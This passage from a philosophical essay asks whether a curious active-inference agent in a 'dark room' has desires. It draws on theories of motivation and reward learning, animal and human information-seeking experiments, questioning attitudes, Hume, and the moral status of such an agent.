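Krupnik, who counts even bacteria as motivated, traces all motivation to a few expectations built into living things. An organism expects to go on existing, to act in ways that protect its existence, and to reproduce. A hungry person who opens the fridge is acting on an expectation of being well fed that comes with being the kind of creature she is.

An agent with flat preferences cannot have such expectations. An agent that expected to survive would favour some outcomes over others, as an animal favours a full stomach over an empty one, but the agent in the dark room favours none. On Krupnik's theory, it is hard to see where its motivation could come from. He could reply that his theory is about organisms, which must act to stay alive, whereas a computer keeps a program running whatever the program does. But then the theory would explain why organisms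 are motivated, but would not show that only organisms can be.

One could also count information among the basic needs, since White, in *Seeking Uncertainty*, suggests that curiosity may be as central to animal life as seeking food and shelter. But an animal that goes without food gets weaker, while the agent is in the same condition after a thousand steps in the dark as after one.

The agent comes closer to another of Krupnik's conditions, the ability to delay acting. A honeybee can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying to the food, while bacteria can't hold back in this way. Krupnik says that systems that plan have a real kind of agency because they can delay their actions, and that waiting benefits them by letting them gain information. The agent in the dark room plans, because it compares the likely results of waiting and of using the lamp before it does either.

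According to Krupnik, feeling turns this kind of planning into desire. He puts "raw desire", a conscious expectation of feeling better, at the top of his hierarchy. For example, someone's raw desire for a sweet is about feeling better, not about the sweet. Below raw desire he puts general desires, such as the desire for fairness, and curiosity. He describes curiosity as a desire for knowledge and certainty that doesn't depend on any particular opportunity to learn, and notes that Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer modelled it as the information-gain term in expected free energy.

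The agent therefore has the term that represents curiosity, but not the raw desire that Krupnik places above it. He holds that systems without feelings don't yet have desires, so he would have to say that the same term represents a desire in a person but only a motive in the agent. This position is consistent, but it places the difference in the rest of the system rather than in the drive itself.

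### Why curiosity feels good

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, complain that theories of information seeking don't explain why it feels good to be curious. They suggest that an organism is sensitive to how fast it is reducing its prediction errors, and that it feels good when the errors fall and bad when they rise. On their account, the organism experiences these feelings in its body as a readiness to act.

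We can apply this to the dark room by using the agent's uncertainty in place of its prediction errors. Suppose the agent has looked at the dim lamp once and seen red, so it expects a second look to lower its uncertainty by 0.146 nats. If it sees red again, its uncertainty falls by 0.259 nats, which is better than it expected. If it sees blue, its uncertainty rises by 0.368 nats.

An organism that kept track of this would enjoy the second red and dislike the blue. If it had seen blue first, it would enjoy a second blue instead. This seems to fit curiosity, since we can enjoy making progress without caring what the answer is.

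The standard agent calculates how much it expects to learn from an action, but it doesn't check afterwards whether it learned more or less than that. A programmer could add this check with a line of code. The agent could then use the result to adjust its precision, which is one of the functions Kiverstein and colleagues give to feeling. They would probably still deny that the agent felt anything, since it has no body to prepare for action.

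*Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) extends the idea to desire. Some of a creature's predictions take priority over others, and its feelings help set how much it relies on each one in its current situation. As a result, it experiences its surroundings as a range of possible actions and feels drawn to some of them. To a thirsty person, for example, a glass of water stands out from everything else on the table.

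The lamp stands out for the agent too, but only because it has the lowest score. The agent has no priorities among outcomes for the lamp to serve, and its precision stays at the value the designer set, however well or badly things are going.

Theories like these may describe human desire well without showing that every motivated system needs feelings. Krupnik himself says that people do many things out of habit, without desire or awareness. The answer also depends on what counts as a feeling. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on the Brains blog, argues that pleasure can be unconscious, citing the reward signals that the gut sends to the brain in response to sugar and fat. If so, a theory that ties desire to pleasure doesn't necessarily tie it to consciousness, and an artificial agent might meet its conditions more easily.

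### Learning from reward

Timothy Schroeder defended the reward-based theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. According to *Desire's Own Reasons*, they hold that to desire something is for one's reward system to constitute it as a reward. A reward in this sense produces a learning signal that makes whatever led to the reward more likely in future.

To see what the theory requires, suppose there is a new ball in the dark room on every trial. A simple reward learner gets an internal reward equal to the information it gains, so each time it uses the dim lamp on a new ball, it gets a reward of 0.368 nats. It starts by valuing the lamp at zero and moves its estimate halfway towards the reward after each trial. Its estimate is 0.184 after one trial, 0.276 after two and 0.322 after three. Its liking for the lamp grows because using the lamp has led to reward.

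The active inference agent calculates the value of 0.368 before it first touches the switch, and using the lamp successfully doesn't increase its motivation. If someone then told both agents that the bulb had broken, the active inference agent would immediately lose its motivation to use the lamp, but the simple reward learner would have to try the lamp several times before its estimate fell close to zero.

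By Schroeder's standard, then, the active inference agent doesn't desire to learn, even though it picks the most informative lamp. It can learn how the lamp works by counting what it sees, but this isn't learning from reward, because no outcome counts as a success. The curious game-playing agents that Burda and colleagues trained do learn from reward, since prediction errors strengthen the behaviour that led to them. By the same standard, such an agent may have a desire even when it is watching a noisy television.

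This result looks strange if we want desires to explain what agents do, but less so if desire is a natural kind, like water, whose nature scientists have to discover. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder reasons that to be rewarded, in the ordinary sense, is to be given something one desires, and that learning theory reveals what rewards are. If its rewards are also rewards in the ordinary sense, then learning theory also reveals what desires are.

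The argument depends on treating two senses of "reward" as the same: getting what one wants and receiving a learning signal. These may well go together in mammals, but one could still ask why they must go together in every possible agent, including one that can calculate the value of an action without having been rewarded for it.

### Monkeys that choose to know early

If information is a reward for animals, their curiosity could be a desire even by Schroeder's standard. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) tested whether information is a reward for two macaques. On each trial, a monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it. A cue then appeared for just over two seconds, followed by a large or small drink of water. The large drink was more than 20 times the size of the small one, and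 the two were equally likely whichever target the monkey chose.

One colour was followed by a cue whose shape showed which drink was coming, and the other by a cue whose shape was random. Within a few days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other monkey was choosing it nearly always.

In a second task, the researchers tested whether the monkeys wanted the information so that they could prepare their mouths for the water. They added another cue, which always showed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds before it arrived. The monkeys still preferred to find out straight away. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the colour that was now informative.

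Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded 47 neurons that they identified as probably releasing dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. They had selected neurons that responded to the water, and these also tended to respond more strongly to the informative target than to the random one. The difference was greater in the monkey with the stronger preference and, in the other monkey, during sessions when its preference was stronger.

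The monkeys treated advance information as worth having, but Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say the experiment doesn't show why. A monkey might like the sign of a large drink more than it dislikes the sign of a small one. If the first is worth 1 and the second −0.5, the informative colour is worth 0.25 on average, and the monkey will choose it without caring about uncertainty. It might also enjoy looking forward to a large drink, which researchers call savouring.

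*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a later experiment in which monkeys chose between targets that provided information always, half the time or never. They preferred the targets that provided it more often. Neurons in the lateral habenula, another brain area, responded differently to the same cue depending on whether the monkey had chosen the target that always provided information or the one that provided it half the time. This looks like a response to getting more or less information than expected. But *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* reports that its findings, from recordings in people, fit both an intrinsic value of information and savouring.

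*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar experiments with other species. Pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it is only a fifth as profitable. Rats and mice also prefer it, but a study of goldfish found no preference. If pigeons wanted to reduce their uncertainty, they should be interested in cues that clearly signal only bad outcomes, but they don't seem to be. Rats prefer the informative option even without a noticeable signal that food is coming, which is harder to explain by a liking for good news.

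If one of these explanations is right, the animals' preference differs from the drive of an agent with flat preferences, which has no good news to enjoy. Timing also matters, because both of the monkeys' options eventually revealed the size of the drink, at the latest when the water arrived. An agent that added up everything it would learn in a trial, without counting anything twice, would gain 0.693 nats either way and be indifferent between the colours. It would share the monkeys' preference if, for example, it gave less weight to what it learned later. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a preference about when to find out, of the kind Kreps and Porteus described, than for a preference for information as such.

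### Electric shocks for the secret of a magic trick

Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, studied curiosity about answers that don't predict any reward. They showed 32 people short videos of magic tricks, each followed by a wheel of fortune with a chance of losing between about 17% and 83%. Participants who gambled and won might find out after the experiment how the trick worked, while those who lost could expect an electric shock. The researchers demonstrated the shock beforehand and left the electrodes on during the task. On other trials the prize was food, and the participants had fasted beforehand.

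People gambled less often when a shock was more likely and more often when they were more curious. A one-unit rise in curiosity, as scaled in the analysis, multiplied the odds of gambling by about 3.2, and the same rise in how much they wanted the food multiplied them by about 3.1.

To test whether curiosity made people underestimate the danger, Lau and colleagues asked 29 more people to estimate their chances before deciding. Curiosity again made them more likely to gamble but had no measurable effect on their estimates.

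Another 61 people did the task in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. The nucleus accumbens was more active while people viewed a trick, question or food if they then accepted the gamble. The caudate nucleus was also more active when they decided to accept. Both are parts of the striatum, a region involved in responding to rewards. The pattern was broadly the same for curiosity and hunger, although in the scanner the appeal of the food influenced people's choices more strongly.

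Lau and colleagues suggest that curiosity can trigger "wanting", a strong urge that can overcome the prospect of harm. Their experiment resembles the test that Spurrett recommends, since participants risked the same shocks for answers as for food. The experiment is also closer to the case of the lamp than the monkeys' task is, because people who learn how a trick works don't find out whether something good is coming.

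The scans are weaker evidence than the choices. Lau and colleagues caution that the striatum has other functions, and their analysis of how its parts influence one another is correlational. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* found activity in similar areas when people chose to look at images of death or violence, but warns against concluding that they found the images rewarding. Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010), in *Dopamine in motivational control*, review evidence that some dopamine neurons respond to unpleasant or alerting events, not only to rewards.

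### Why shared brain circuits don't settle the artificial case

If better experiments showed that information is a reward for monkeys and people, their curiosity would be a desire on Schroeder's theory because of its role in learning from reward. The agent in the dark room doesn't learn this way, so on that theory it would still have no desire. On the theory that desires are dispositions to act, the monkeys' choices already gave us good reason to think they wanted the information, and the recordings add evidence about how desire works in a monkey's brain. An agent without neurons could have the same disposition.

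The two cases are similar. In monkeys, the same dopamine neurons respond to water and information, and in the agent, expected free energy measures preferences and information in the same units. But a designer can make the agent's preferences uniform so that only information affects its choices, whereas a monkey that wants to know about its next drink also wants the drink.

The usual explanation of why brains would value information doesn't apply to the agent either. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that an animal should look for places where cues that predict rewards are plentiful, because its learning depends on them. This explains why an animal with rewards to predict would be curious, but the agent has none.

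### Curiosity as an attitude towards a question

Some philosophers think that curiosity is distinct from both belief and desire. In "Question-Directed Attitudes" (2013), Jane Friedman argues that when someone wonders or is curious, the content of her attitude is a question. For example, a person might believe that a ball is red, want it to be red, or wonder what colour it is. Peter Carruthers argues in "Basic Questions" (2018) that people and other animals have questioning attitudes of this kind, which move them to look for answers and don't reduce to a desire to know.

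One of his reasons is that a desire to know seems to require the concept of knowledge. A baby or a rat can explore without thinking about its own knowledge. The version of the agent that scores its policies by risk and ambiguity supports this point, because it looks for answers without comparing its present beliefs with those it would have later.

A question also avoids the difficulty about direction of fit. "Which colour is the ball?" doesn't describe the world, so it can't be false, and it doesn't specify how the ball should be. The agent's even split between red and blue, together with its tendency to look, could plausibly be a questioning attitude.

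The comparison is less convincing for the agent that keeps tossing a coin. Someone curious about which face was up would be satisfied once she saw it, whereas the agent behaves as if it liked answering questions in general. Friedman also thinks that someone who believes she has the answer to a question shouldn't go on inquiring into it. The agent's interest fades gradually, so we couldn't identify a point at which it had made up its mind.

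A Humean might accept all of this, since Davidson's "pro-attitudes" may include a questioning attitude that moves someone to act. Carruthers and the Humean would then agree that the agent needs something besides belief, but disagree about whether curiosity is a desire in the ordinary sense.

Hume's own account of curiosity is more demanding. In "Of curiosity, or the love of truth", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he says that truth pleases us mainly because of the effort and ability we use to discover it. He compares philosophy to hunting. A rich man who doesn't need the food enjoys shooting partridges but not crows, because he considers crows useless. The chase gives him most of the pleasure, but the prey has to be useful to hold his attention. Similarly, he thinks we must regard a truth as important to enjoy searching for it.

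That doesn't fit an agent that makes no effort and has no use for the answer. But Hume also discusses people who want to know all about their neighbours' lives. He explains that doubt is unpleasant because it makes our thoughts jump from one idea to another, and that a firm belief brings relief. He adds that this happens only when the subject affects us strongly enough. A newcomer to a town may not care about its gossip, but he becomes as curious as everyone else once he gets to know the people.

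The agent's belief is evenly divided between red and blue, much like the doubt Hume describes, but nothing indicates that this is unpleasant for it. It also has no equivalent of getting to know the town, since it seeks information about every hidden state in its model from the start. Many modern Humeans would call its drive a desire because of what it does, but Hume would probably have asked whether the agent's uncertainty made it uneasy.

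### What the agent could be owed

The answer matters to some theories of which beings deserve moral consideration. In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer argues that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. On this view, if the agent can do neither, we don't wrong it by removing the lamp before it has seen the ball.

Carruthers took a different view in "Sympathy and Subjectivity" (1999). He imagined a person called Phenumb, who has desires and pursues them but feels nothing when he succeeds or fails. Carruthers argued that it is still bad for Phenumb not to get what he wants, and that we can sympathise with him. By the same reasoning, removing the lamp might harm the agent if its drive is a desire. However, Phenumb is otherwise an ordinary person, with conscious thoughts and plans, so our sympathy for him may depend on much more than his desires.

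In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans" who are conscious but have no pleasure, pain or emotions. They can still have intellectual and moral goals, and Chalmers argues that their lives matter. On his view, a being whose only goal was to find things out could therefore matter morally, but only if it were conscious. An ability to rank lamps is very little evidence of consciousness.

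If desire alone were enough to give an agent an interest, a designer could create or remove one by adding the dust on the shelf to the agent's model or deleting it. People who base moral standing on desire would then have to accept that such an interest has some moral weight, or explain what else a desire needs to have it.
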